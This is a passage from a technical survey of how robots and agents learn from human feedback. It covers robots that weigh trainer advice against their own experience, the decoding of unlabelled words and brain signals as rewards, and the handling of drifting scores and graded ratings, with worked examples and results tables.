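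Twenty people with little or no experience of robots tested the system on two tasks. In the first, a robot arm had to add lemon juice and sugar to a cocktail, and a "bad" rating did not always mean that the robot had chosen the wrong action. One person rejected the robot's proposals until it chose the right action, then rated that action "bad" because the first proposal had been wrong. The robot's learning suffered in that session. Others sometimes used "bad" to criticise the way the robot grasped an object, although they agreed with the choice of action.

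The second task tested self-confidence. The robot had to sort objects into two boxes by weight, but users could see only that the objects were orange or blue and could not feel their weight. Anyone who guessed that colour mattered would give wrong advice about the box. Users could still help with the rest of the task, since they knew the robot had to fetch an object before sorting it.

All the users' robots learned the task within 20 rounds. The median robot needed 12 rounds when users could suggest actions, 11 when they could rate them, and 16.5 without human input. Koert and colleagues did not have users train a robot without self-confidence, so these results do not separate the benefit of good advice from any benefit of resisting bad advice. In simulation, random advice about the boxes slowed learning, and self-confidence removed this effect. But the simulated users accepted every objection,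 while some real users refused to, particularly if they did not understand the robot's reasons.

Self-confidence resembles self-referential processing because both robots compare human input with an internal record before they act on it. The coached robot compares a signal with the same trainer's earlier signals, so it can detect a change but not a mistake that she makes every time. Koert's robot compares advice with the results of its own actions, so it can detect that a consistent trainer is wrong about the boxes. But it needs a programmed reward, which the coached robot was meant to make unnecessary. Unlike the coached robot, Koert's robot also tells users when their advice conflicts with its record.

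Neither record yields a measure of confidence. In the sorting task, β stayed at 0 for the first seven rounds, then rose by 0.2 per round until it reached 1, and it would have done so even if the robot had learned nothing. Koert and colleagues chose this schedule by hand after seeing how long the task usually took to learn, and they acknowledge that it does not represent real confidence in the policy.

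Suppose the robot arm with the cup can take a short route near the table's edge or a longer one across the middle. The short route gives a reward of +10 if the cup arrives, but one time in five the cup falls and the reward is −50, so the average is −2. The longer route always gives +8. There is a 51% chance that the first three trips along the edge all succeed, in which case the robot values the short route at 10. If the trainer then recommends the longer route, a robot with β = 1 tells her that the edge is better. If she gives in, the robot will keep using the edge until a cup falls. If that happens on the fourth trip, the short route's average drops to −5 and the robot learns that she was right.

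A better measure would make β depend on how much experience the robot has in the particular situation. Advise comes closer, because its agent estimates the uncertainty of its own values and gives less weight to the uncertain ones. But Griffith and colleagues found that this estimated uncertainty also fell too quickly, and they had to adjust the amount of exploration by hand.

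## 2013–2026: Learning what an unlabelled reaction means

In Advise, SABL and COACH, the designer decides in advance which signal means "good". An agent that learns from a trainer's own words, gestures or brain activity isn't given the meanings of those signals. It can record that the trainer said "ba" after one movement and "ko" after another, but it has no label showing which was praise.

The usual remedy is calibration, in which the agent collects reactions to behaviour whose quality is already known. Austermann and Yamada (2009), in *Learning to Understand Expressions of Approval and Disapproval through Game-Based Training Tasks*, had an AIBO robot dog play simple games, such as finding pairs of matching cards. The robot had the rules of each game, so it could make good and bad moves on purpose and record how its user reacted. The software grouped similar utterances and then linked each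 group to approval or disapproval, without a dictionary. It also learned from touch, which made up 21% of the feedback people gave the robot in an earlier study by the same researchers. Speech made up 78% and gesture less than 1%.

*Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) studies the reverse case, in which the robot has a reward function or feedback it understands and has to work out the meaning of the trainer's other signals, such as pointing left.

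Both approaches use something known to interpret something unknown. Jonathan Grizou and his colleagues asked whether an agent could start without knowing either the task or the meaning of the signals.

### Learning the task and the signals together

*Robot Learning Simultaneously a Task and How to Interpret Human Instructions* (Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer, 2013) simulated a teacher whose spoken words the robot did not know. A word could be feedback, such as "good", or guidance, such as "go left". The robot learned the task and what the words meant at the same time, even when the signals were noisy, and could reuse the words in later tasks. When it already understood some of the teacher's words, additional unknown words still helped.

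Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014), in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, give a more general method. The agent has a list of possible goals, and for each goal it can work out which movements would be right. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It assumes that one of the goals is the trainer's.
2. It labels each past signal "good" or "bad", depending on whether the movement was right for that goal.
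3. It checks whether signals with the same label resemble each other and differ from those with the other label.
4. It repeats this for every goal and prefers the one whose labels fit the signals best.

Suppose a robot moves on a T-shaped track, and the trainer wants it to reach either the left or the right end of the bar. It starts on the stem and makes six movements.

| Movement | Trainer's sound | Label if the goal is left | Label if the goal is right |
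|---|---|---|---|
| Up the stem | "ba" | good | good |
| Down the stem | "ko" | bad | bad |
| Up the stem | "ba" | good | good |
| Left along the bar | "ba" | good | bad |
| Right along the bar | "ko" | bad | good |
| Left along the bar | "ba" | good | bad |

If the goal is left, "ba" always means good and "ko" always means bad. If the goal is right, each sound would have to mean good half the time and bad the other half.

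To turn this into a score, the agent can hide one signal at a time and predict it from the other five. A simple estimate for the probability of a sound is

(number of other signals with the same label and the same sound + 1) / (number of other signals with the same label + 2).

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate from reaching 0 when there are few examples. With the left goal, the estimate is 4/5 for each of the four "ba"s and 2/3 for each of the two "ko"s. With the right goal, it is 1/2 for each "ba" and 1/4 for each "ko". The scores are therefore

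left: (4/5)⁴ × (2/3)² ≈ 0.182

right: (1/2)⁴ × (1/4)² ≈ 0.004.

The left goal has 98% of the total. Grizou and colleagues let their agent act on a goal once that goal's share exceeds 90% when compared with each of the other goals.

Real signals are not two tidy sounds. A brain signal in their experiments consists of 34 numbers, and no two are identical. For each possible goal, the agent therefore fits one bell-shaped distribution to the signals labelled good and another to those labelled bad. It scores the goal by

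P(D | ξ) ≈ ∏ᵢ Σₗ Σₗ′ p(eᵢ | l′) p(l′ | l) p(l | sᵢ, aᵢ, ξ).

D is the record so far, ξ the assumed goal, and eᵢ the signal after action aᵢ in state sᵢ. The last factor represents the label that the goal implies, with a 10% allowance for trainer mistakes. The middle factor is the probability that a classifier trained on the other signals would change label l to l′, and the first measures how well the signal fits l′. A wrong goal mixes good and bad signals under the same label, so the signal distributions for the two labels overlap and the score falls.

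Once the agent has identified a goal, it knows the correct labels for most past signals. It can therefore start the next task with a rough idea of which signals mean "good".

### Why mirror-image goals look the same

Suppose the robot in the example never goes down the stem. It alternates left and right along the bar for six moves, hearing "ba" after each move left and "ko" after each move right. If the goal is on the left, "ba" means good and "ko" means bad. If the goal is on the right, the meanings are reversed. Both explanations fit all six sounds perfectly, and both get a score of (3/4)⁶ ≈ 0.18. Their scores would stay equal however long the robot continued this way.

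Movements on the stem have the opposite problem. Going up is right for both goals, so the robot can learn from these movements that "ba" means good, but not which goal is correct. It needs both kinds of movement because it learns the code on the stem and can then use it on the bar to find the goal.

Grizou and colleagues have the agent plan for this by calculating, for each possible movement, how much the expected signal differs between the remaining goals. The agent then heads for the places where it differs most. After many movements along the bar, for example, the agent expects "ba" after a step to the left under either goal, but the sound it expects after a step down the stem depends on the goal. This is like trying a slow movement with the cup to find out what an earlier "bad" referred to, except that here the agent is also uncertain what the word itself means.

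An agent that just pursues the currently most likely goal rarely collects this evidence. In grid simulations, this agent did worst, and the planner did better than one that considered only uncertainty about the task. Random movement also worked quite well, but Grizou and colleagues attribute this to the grid's simple layout and expect larger differences in a complex maze.

### Brain signals without a calibration session

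The method is most useful where calibration is a burden. When people see a machine make a mistake, their brains produce an error-related potential, a brief electrical response that scalp electrodes can record in an electroencephalogram (EEG). It has a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive peak after 200 to 500 milliseconds (Poole and Lee, 2021, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*). Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), in *Errare machinale est*, conclude from more than a decade of research that software can detect single responses without averaging over repetitions. But the signals differ between people, and a conventional decoder needs 30 to 40 minutes of calibration to reach about 80% accuracy.

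Grizou and colleagues tested their method on EEG recordings from an earlier study, in which people had watched a device move towards or away from a target. In the simulation, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid had to find out which square was the goal. With the clearest recordings, which a trained classifier could decode with more than 90% accuracy, the agent completed about 20 tasks in 500 steps. It made no mistakes on the first task, whereas decoders with a fixed calibration period often chose the wrong goal. With less clear signals, it took longer but rarely guessed. With artificial signals, it could not identify any goal within 500 steps if a trained classifier would have been less than 60% accurate.

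Recordings cannot respond to the agent, however. A person who thinks the robot has misunderstood may change how she reacts, and Grizou and colleagues did not know whether their method could adapt to such changes.

Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, tried a similar method with eight people in real time. Each person watched a cursor on a 5 × 5 grid and mentally judged its movements, which came about every three seconds. Only the person knew the target. The session lasted 500 steps, or about 50 minutes, and a new target appeared whenever the cursor reached the position the system had inferred as the current target. The researchers then used the same signals to simulate a decoder with standard calibration.

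| Average per person | Self-calibration, live | Standard calibration, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Steps used for calibration | 0 | 202 |
| Steps to the first target, including calibration | 165 | 306 |
| Correct targets in 500 steps | 6.88 | 3.97 |
| Wrong targets in 500 steps | 1.50 | 0.10 |

The cursor took 165 steps to reach the first target but only about 60 for each later one, because the system could reuse what it had learned about the signals. The number of correct targets ranged from 2 for one person to 16 for another.

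The faster start reduced accuracy. About 18% of the targets that the cursor reached were wrong, compared with about 2% in the simulation. That error rate may be acceptable in a game but not in a wheelchair. Iturrate and colleagues suggest that the early decoder was still unstable, and that people may have been confused when the cursor explored instead of heading for the target. They propose starting with a few minutes of ordinary calibration and then letting the decoder adapt.

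Opposite corners of the grid are as hard to tell apart as the two ends of the bar, since almost every step towards one leads away from the other. The researchers dealt with this in two ways. They let the cursor indicate that it had reached the goal. Doing so in the middle of the grid is wrong whichever corner is the goal, so the person's response shows the agent what a "bad" signal looks like. They also built in the knowledge that brain responses to errors are stronger on average than responses to correct movements, which the agent used in place of a calibration session with each person.

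It also relied on the trainer to keep the same target until the cursor arrived. As Grizou's thesis, *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*, explains, the approach requires a limited set of possible tasks that includes the right one. If the trainer wants a task outside that set, the agent can only pick the closest match.

The agent also does not learn the form of the lesson. It assumes that each signal judges the action it has just taken. *Pragmatic Frames for Teaching and Learning in Human–Robot Interaction* (Vollmer, Wrede and colleagues, 2016) uses "pragmatic frame" for a familiar routine that tells a learner what to expect, such as a parent pointing at a picture, asking for its name and then supplying it. The paper reviews 15 robot-teaching studies and criticises how narrowly robots use such frames. People combine many frames and learn new ones, whereas a robot usually has one fixed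 routine, chosen by its designer. If a trainer uses "ba" to encourage the next movement, as many of Sophie's trainers would have done, an agent that treats it as a judgement of the last movement will attach it to the wrong action.

### Interaction-grounded learning

Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, study a related problem in which the agent has no list of goals and makes separate decisions instead of a sequence of steps. In each round, the agent observes a context, chooses one of K actions and observes a reaction. Each round also has a reward of 1 or 0, which the agent never sees. For instance, the context might be the brain activity of a person thinking of the number 5. The agent displays a 7, and the reaction is her brain activity when she sees it.

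The agent has to learn two things at once: a policy π, which chooses an action for each context, and a decoder ψ, which turns each reaction y into an estimated reward between 0 and 1. It can't simply look for the pair with the highest estimated reward, because a decoder that reads every reaction as praise would win. Xie and colleagues instead compare the policy with one that they know to be poor, such as choosing at random:

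maximise V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ).

V(π, ψ) is the average reward the decoder outputs when the agent follows π. A decoder that always outputs 1 now scores 1 − 1 = 0.

To see why this can work, write V(π) for the share of rounds in which the policy really succeeds. Let p₁ be the decoder's average output after a success and p₀ its average output after a failure. Then

V(π, ψ) = V(π) p₁ + (1 − V(π)) p₀

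and the objective becomes

(V(π) − V(π_bad)) × (p₁ − p₀).

The first factor measures how much better the policy is than the poor policy, and the second measures how well the decoder separates success from failure. The agent can't observe either factor, but it can estimate their product from the reactions.

This requires the reaction to contain information about the reward. Given the reward, the reaction must also not depend on the context or the action, so that a "well done" looks the same whatever the agent did. Otherwise p₁ and p₀ would differ between policies and the formula would not hold.

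An agent that always chooses wrongly and reads every reaction backwards also gets a positive score, because the product of two negative factors is positive. The third assumption breaks this symmetry by requiring random choice to fail often enough for the correct pair to score higher. The table gives the scores for tasks with one right action per context, when the policy is either always right or always wrong.

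| Number of actions | Always right, perfect decoder | Always wrong, reversed decoder | p₁ − p₀ that the best decoder must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 (impossible) |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

An agent with two actions faces the same dilemma as the robot on the bar of the T. If it has ten, a random action is usually wrong, so the agent can treat the more common kind of reaction as disapproval, and even a rather poor decoder is enough.

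Xie and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions and with enough data, the learned policy falls short of the best available policy by at most 2ε / (p₁* − p₀*). The denominator is the best available decoder's separation, and ε is a statistical error that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as many. For an agent that learns while it acts, the total loss after T rounds grows in proportion to T^(2/3), so the average loss per round approaches zero.

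They also prove that sorting the reactions into groups first and then learning a policy can fail. Suppose the reactions are images of handwritten digits, where one digit means success and the other nine mean failure. If an agent guesses at random among ten actions, it succeeds one time in ten, so all ten digits appear equally often. The images alone can't show which digit means success, so the agent has to notice which one becomes more common when it chooses its actions differently.

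The experiment used a simpler version. The agent saw a handwritten digit and guessed its value, then received an image of a 1 if it was right and of a 0 if it was wrong. After 60,000 examples, it recognised 82.2% of digits correctly. An agent that was told outright whether each guess was right reached 85.6%, and one that learned from the correct answers reached 90.6%. Accuracy was therefore only 3.4 percentage points lower without an explicit reward, but no human trainer took part, and a 1 always meant success. Real trainers change their standards, as the participants who judged the virtual dog did, but the proofs assume that the meaning of a reaction stays the same.

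### When the reaction also reveals the action

The second assumption is often false. When a person sees a 7 on a screen, her brain activity reflects the number as well as her opinion of it. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) therefore allows the reaction to depend on both the reward and the action. The reaction still must not depend on the context once the reward and action are given.

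An example adapted from theirs shows how the original method fails. The person thinks of a number from 1 to 10 and the agent displays one. The person's reaction is the displayed number if the guess is wrong and the next number up if it is right, with 1 following 10. The agent sees all ten reactions equally often whether it always guesses correctly or guesses at random, so every decoder gives the correct policy a score of 0. But an agent that always displays 1 sees the reaction "1" in 90% of rounds, compared with 10% under random guessing. A decoder that treats "1" as praise gives this useless policy a score of 0.8.

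The new method avoids this by treating each action separately. For the action "display 7", it learns a function f(x), which predicts from the context whether 7 is right, and a decoder ψ(y), which judges the same thing from the reaction. It chooses the pair that maximises

E[f(x) ψ(y)] − E[f(x)] E[ψ(y)],

where E stands for the average over rounds in which the agent displayed 7. This is the covariance of the two outputs, which is high when they rise and fall together. If the person is thinking of 7 in one round out of ten and both functions are correct, it is 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09. A decoder that always outputs 1 gets 0.1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0. But if both functions are reversed, the result is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.09 again, so the agent has separated right from wrong without knowing which is which.

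Xie, Saran and colleagues show that no method can tell which reactions mean success without further information, because every environment has a counterpart with the opposite rewards and the same reactions. To settle the question, they use a baseline policy whose success rate for each action is known to be well below one half, or well above it. For example, under random guessing, "display 7" should be right about 10% of the time. If the decoder's output puts the rate at 90%, the agent reverses the decoder's labels.

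Tests of the method used standard classification datasets and a simulated number-guessing task with real human brain scans. As in 2021, nobody reacted to the agent while it learned. In a live system, the designer would also have to know the baseline's approximate success rate for every action. That is easy in a number-guessing task, but harder when a trainer judges whether a robot carried a cup carefully or a user writes a reply to a language model.

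### Faces and blood flow as feedback

Spontaneous reactions are an attractive source of feedback because they require no extra effort from the trainer. EMPATHIC, by Cui and colleagues, and DQN-TAMER (2018), by Arakawa and colleagues, used facial reactions as feedback for reinforcement learning. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) object that some such methods still require people to adjust their expressions deliberately. Smiling on purpose, as people did in Suzuki's ball-sorting experiment, is similar to pressing a button.

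The researchers recorded the brain activity of 25 people with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses a headband that shines infrared light into the front of the head to measure changes in blood flow. fNIRS tolerates more movement than EEG but is much slower, with a delay of 5 to 7 seconds. The participants watched or controlled an agent in one of three tasks: a robot arm that moved a cube, a spacecraft that had to land between flags, and the game Flappy Bird. When they only watched, the agent performed well until a random moment, then badly for the rest of the attempt. The researchers trained software to classify the agent's performance from the brain recordings. One version distinguished optimal from suboptimal performance, and the other added a third, worst-case level.

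They report the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of the decoder's "bad" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of truly bad moments that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 50 of 100 moments are bad, and the decoder calls 60 moments bad, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 40/60 ≈ 0.67, its recall is 40/50 = 0.80, and its F1 is about 0.73. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a decoder that labels moments bad only when it is certain will score low if it misses many of the others. With three levels, one can calculate F1 for each and average the scores.

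| Average F1 | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Separate decoder for each person | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| One decoder for a group, tested on the same people | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Group decoder, tested on a new person | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| The same, after calibration with 20% of that person's data | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The last two rows are averages over the six combinations of task and role. Without calibration, the group decoder was no better than guessing for a new person, which is a setback for using brain signals as feedback straight away.

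Finer levels are harder to read because neighbouring ones produce similar signals, and some of the group decoders struggled to separate them. Whether an extra level is worth having depends on how many errors it adds. If all levels are equally common and errors are spread evenly, an F1 of 0.67 for two levels corresponds to about 0.09 bits per reading, and 0.46 for three levels to about 0.05 bits, so the finer scale conveys less information. With separate decoders for each person, the same calculation gives about 0.26 bits for two levels and about 0.52, twice as much, for three.

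The scores for individuals may be too optimistic, however. The decoder uses windows of 5 to 7 seconds that start only 1 or 2 seconds apart, so neighbouring windows share most of their data. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, much of the test data also appears in the training data.

Santaniello and colleagues also tried to predict a continuous measure of how far the agent's action was from a good one. For people whose data were in the training set, the prediction explained about 80% of the variation. For new people, it explained at best 1% before calibration and 23% after.

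### A readable signal is not yet a lesson

The fNIRS study did not train an agent. It presents decoding as a first step and leaves connecting it to reinforcement learning for later. Stopping at decoding is common in the field. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2022) notes that several studies of error-related potentials aim only to show that the signal appears and can be detected in a given experiment. However, Santaniello and colleagues cite three studies from 2020 to 2023 that used such signals in training an agent and found that it learned more efficiently.

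A decoder's accuracy doesn't reliably predict what an agent will learn, partly because it doesn't show when the errors occur. Suppose a decoder classifies the trainer's reactions to the cup-carrying arm correctly 95% of the time, but always classifies her concentration as disapproval when the arm sets the cup down. The arm will learn to carry the cup well but to avoid setting it down. An agent with a less accurate decoder that makes errors at random would eventually learn the whole task.

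In Iturrate's experiment, a weak decoder was enough to guide a cursor to most of its targets. Standard calibration with the participants' signals gave an average accuracy of only 68%, but the system could compensate by combining many uncertain readings and choosing among only 25 goals. Without a list of goals, an agent using the same decoder would have needed far more feedback.

In the fNIRS study, the label "bad" means that the agent performed badly by the researchers' own measure, not that the participant thought so. If a participant missed an error, or admired a daring landing outside the flags, a decoder that read their reaction correctly would be scored as wrong. And if the decoder only reproduces the researchers' measure, the agent could learn from that measure directly. Brain signals become useful when no such measure exists, but that is also when the decoder's accuracy is hardest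 to check.

Finally, people react differently once the agent starts to learn. Several participants described watching the spacecraft and the Flappy Bird agent as "boring", and an improving agent makes fewer errors to react to. People may also be doing something else while they watch. Yasuhara and Nambu (2025) expected divided attention to weaken the brain's response to errors, so in *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control* they had participants balance a ball on a board while trying to move a cursor by imagining movements. A weak response could then be as ambiguous as silence, since it could mean that the agent did well, that the trainer was busy, or that she had stopped caring.

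## 2016–2026: Scores and degrees in place of good and bad

Graded feedback helps only if the agent knows how the trainer uses the scale. Otherwise, replacing "good" and "bad" with a score from 0 to 10 may still leave the feedback ambiguous.

In 2016, El Asri and colleagues proposed learning from scores, which they called score-based inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. According to *Using Graph-Aware Reinforcement Learning to Identify Winning Strategies in Diplomacy Games* (2021), the expert in their version only scores the behaviour of others, who can have any level of skill, and the method allows for mistakes in the scores.

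Scores for whole journeys can yield rewards for single steps. For example, the robot arm carries the cup three times. A flawless journey gets a 10, one with three fast steps gets a 7, and one with two steps near the table's edge gets a 4. If the penalties add up, each fast step lowers the score by 1 point and each step near the edge lowers it by 3. The arm can then predict a score of 6 for a journey with one of each, which it has never tried.

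However, this result assumes that a flawless journey scores 10. If the trainer never gives more than 8, the same scores of 7 and 4 imply that each fast step lowers the score by a third of a point and each step near the edge lowers it by 2 points. A step near the edge is then six times as bad as a fast step instead of three times, so the arm would take more fast steps to avoid the edge.

### The same clips, scored twice

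In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) measured how consistently people use a scale. They filmed a humanoid robot trying to reach and press a green button, and cut the film into three-second clips of one movement each. They recruited 90 people through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half judged each clip as good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The scale had no negative numbers because these would have shown people where "bad" begins.

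Everyone saw 200 clips, and the second hundred were identical to the first. The researchers did not mention the repetition, and three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice it. Any difference in feedback between the two halves therefore came from the trainer, not the robot.

The last column below gives the agreement one would expect if people chose their answers at random, with every answer equally likely.

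| Feedback | What counts as agreement | People agreed with themselves | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same answer | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | Same score | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10 | At most 1 point apart | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10 | At most 2 points apart | 77.7% | 40% |

People rarely repeated an exact score, but with a tolerance of 2 points they were as consistent as the people with two buttons. This tolerance is generous because it counts a 4 and a 6 as agreement even if the trainer meant one as mild criticism and the other as mild praise. The random column suggests that the scores still contain information, although people who favour a few numbers would agree with themselves more often by chance.

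People's standards also shifted between the two halves. The average changed noticeably for 74 of the 90 people, 48 of whom became more generous. After correction for multiple tests, 27 people with the scale and 15 with the buttons gave significantly different feedback the second time. So drift occurs with buttons too, though a scale makes it easier to see. People also differed from each other. On average, the scores of a person using the scale differed significantly from those of 84% of the others in that group, compared with 58% for the buttons.

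Even so, Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in how closely the two kinds of feedback matched the quantities that learning algorithms treat them as, including the advantage in COACH. The scale also took no longer to use, as both groups needed just under half an hour.

### STEADY: finding "good" and "bad" inside the scores

Their algorithm, STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), assumes that a trainer's scores come from two overlapping groups, one for behaviour the trainer likes and one for behaviour the trainer doesn't. It reconstructs the groups while the scores come in:

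1. It labels each of the first 20 scores positive if it is above their average, and negative otherwise.
2. For each later score, it calculates how far apart the groups would be if the score joined the positive group, and how far apart if it joined the negative one.
3. It puts the score in the group that leaves the two further apart.
4. It passes on the label together with a weight, which replaces the original number.

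The distance used is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the scores in one group would have to shift to match those in the other. If every positive score is above every negative one, this equals the difference between the two groups' averages.

Suppose a trainer has given scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8 to good movements and 1, 2, 2 and 3 to bad ones, then becomes stricter. The last column shows a simple alternative that treats every score above 5 as positive.

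| New score | Trainer's opinion | Distance if positive | Distance if negative | STEADY's label | Fixed cutoff at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Good | 4.80 | 4.20 | Positive | Positive |
| 1 | Bad | 3.83 | 5.00 | Negative | Negative |
| 5 | Good | 4.70 | 4.47 | Positive | Negative |
| 1 | Bad | 3.91 | 4.83 | Negative | Negative |
| 4 | Good | 4.48 | 4.50 | Negative | Negative |

STEADY interprets the 5 correctly, unlike the fixed cutoff, but narrowly misinterprets the 4. When its two groups are the same size, its dividing line is halfway between their averages. That line has moved from 4.5 to 4.08, but the trainer's scoring has shifted faster. Old scores stay in the groups, so the line moves more and more slowly as a session goes on. A repair step moves extreme scores from one group to the other when a new score would be plausible in either, but the first four scores here do not trigger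 it.

The weight should be higher for a score that lies far from the opposite group. For such a score, it is

1 + (share of the group between the two averages) + (share between its own average and the score).

If half of the positive scores lie between the two averages and a new score exceeds all the others, its weight is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. For scores on the side facing the other group, the published formula subtracts the first share instead of adding it. Taken literally, the formula gives a score at the centre of its group a weight of 0.5 and one close to the opposite group a weight of nearly 1, although the second score is surely more doubtful.

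Yu and colleagues then trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's recorded feedback and ran it ten times on the robot. Possible returns ranged from −50 to 14. Agents trained on scores with STEADY earned 4.22 more on average than agents trained on good and bad labels. They earned 5.12 more than agents that used the raw scores minus 5, 4.99 more than agents that used the fixed cutoff, and 6.07 more than agents that used the average of the latest 20 scores as the cutoff. All four differences were significant.

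The raw scores did no better than the two buttons, and perhaps slightly worse. The extra levels became useful only after an algorithm had estimated where each trainer's "good" begins. The comparison can't show whether the labels or the weights helped more. The trainers also weren't reacting to a learning robot, so they had no improvement to respond to.

The assumption of two groups can also make STEADY mislabel scores. If a robot starts out fairly competent and earns only 7s, 8s and 9s in the first 20 movements, STEADY will label the lower ones negative, even if the trainer had no complaint.

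### Ratings as ordered classes

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) keeps all the rating levels. The trainer watches a clip and puts it in one of n classes, such as "bad", "ok" and "good". The method then fits a reward model to these ratings. The model predicts a reward for each step, and the discounted rewards are summed to give the clip's return. The method rescales the returns so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

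Each class occupies a stretch between two boundaries, bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁. For a clip with the rescaled return R, the model gives class i a probability proportional to

exp[−k (R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁)],

where k describes how reliably the trainer rates. The product in the exponent is negative only when R lies between the two boundaries, so the class that contains R is the most likely one. The loss is the sum of −log(probability of the class the trainer chose) over all the rated clips.

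For example, with boundaries of 0.3 and 0.7 and k = 30, the model assigns a clip with a predicted return of 0.65 a probability of 0.74 for "ok" and 0.26 for "good", because 0.65 is close to the 0.7 boundary. If the trainer chooses "ok", the loss is 0.30. If the trainer chooses "good", the loss is 1.35 and training raises the predicted rewards a little. If the trainer chooses "bad", the loss is 7.65.

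The method sorts the clips by predicted return and places the boundaries so that each class contains as many clips as the trainer put in it. The trainer doesn't have to specify the boundaries. Suppose ten clips have predicted returns of 0, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A strict trainer calls five bad, three ok and two good, which puts the boundaries at 0.35 and 0.7. A lenient trainer calls one bad, three ok and six good, which puts them at 0.05 and 0.25. "Ok" therefore refers to different behaviour for each trainer, in line with how each uses the word. But the method uses one set of boundaries for all of a trainer's ratings, so a trainer who becomes stricter halfway through is still a problem. White and colleagues list inconsistency and fatigue among the open problems.

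The number of classes that worked well differed by task. In a simulated task with a walking robot, five or six classes beat comparisons of two clips. In another, with a four-legged robot, two or three did, and more classes made learning worse. With real ratings in a running task called Cheetah, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight, though that test had only one rater, who was one of the researchers, and three runs for each number of classes.

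In the larger human study, twenty people without experience of the tasks spent 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and another 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and found rating less demanding. Agents trained on the ratings did as well as those trained on the comparisons, or better. These results support judging one clip at a time, but because the study used only two classes, it did not test fine scales with ordinary trainers.

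*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) argues that this kind of loss ignores order because it treats the classes independently, even though a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. The example above only partly supports this. The loss depends only on the probability of the chosen class, but these probabilities depend on ordered boundaries, and a miss by two classes produces a much larger loss than a miss by one. Later work keeps the ratings but uses them differently. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) fits the reward model with a loss based on ranking. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses the ratings to adjust the policy directly, pushing it further away from low-rated behaviour than from high-rated behaviour.

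### Asking how bad it was, and at what cost

Named levels such as "mild damage" and "severe damage" can leave less room for personal standards than scores such as 4 and 2. Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, use such labels to teach a robot to avoid side effects, like knocking things over on its way to a bin.

With plain approval, the trainer answers yes or no to a proposed action, and the robot records every "no" as severe harm. With annotated approval, the trainer also says whether the harm is mild or severe. The learned penalties are 0 for no harm, 5 for mild harm and 10 for severe harm. Suppose the arm can reach the bin only by bumping into either a cardboard box, which is mild harm, or a glass bowl, which is severe harm. After plain approval, both have a penalty of 10, so the arm takes the shorter route, even if it hits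 the bowl. After annotated approval, the box has a penalty of 5, so the arm takes the route that hits the box.

The extra question takes effort, so the robot decides when a more detailed answer is worth having. It first looks for situations in which its predictions have been wrong. To measure this, it compares the proportions p of none, mild and severe in the latest feedback with the proportions q that it had predicted:

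D = Σ p log (p / q).

If the robot predicted 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for the actions in one situation and the feedback comes to 0.75, 0 and 0.25, D is about 0.27. A perfect prediction would give 0. If the robot had given "severe" a probability of exactly 0, D would be infinite, so a program has to keep each predicted probability above a small minimum. The robot then asks more questions in similar situations. It chooses the form of the question based on how much it has learned from each form so far, how likely the person is to answer, and how much effort the answer takes. Rarely used forms get a bonus so that the robot doesn't settle on one too early.

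Thirty people tested the method on a real robot arm that delivered a plush toy and a rigid box among fragile objects. The arm could ask for approval, a physical correction, a choice between two actions, or a demonstration.

| How the robot chose its questions | Average penalty for side effects |
|---|---|
| Situations and form both adapted | 3.83 |
| Earlier method that chooses the form by information alone | 5.00 |
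| Adapted situations, always a demonstration | 10.50 |
| Adapted form, random situations | 11.55 |

Choosing where to ask for feedback clearly helped. The advantage over the earlier method is less certain, because the difference (1.17) is smaller than the standard error (1.21). People rated approval as the least work and demonstrations as the most, averaging 2.11 and 2.62 on a seven-point scale.

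However, annotated approval was not among the four forms, so the case for severity labels rests on the worked examples and on simulations that included them. The method also assumes that answers are immediate and accurate. If a trainer considered a dented cardboard box severe, the strength of the feedback would become ambiguous again, because the label's meaning would depend on the trainer.

### Continuous feedback from a hovering mouse

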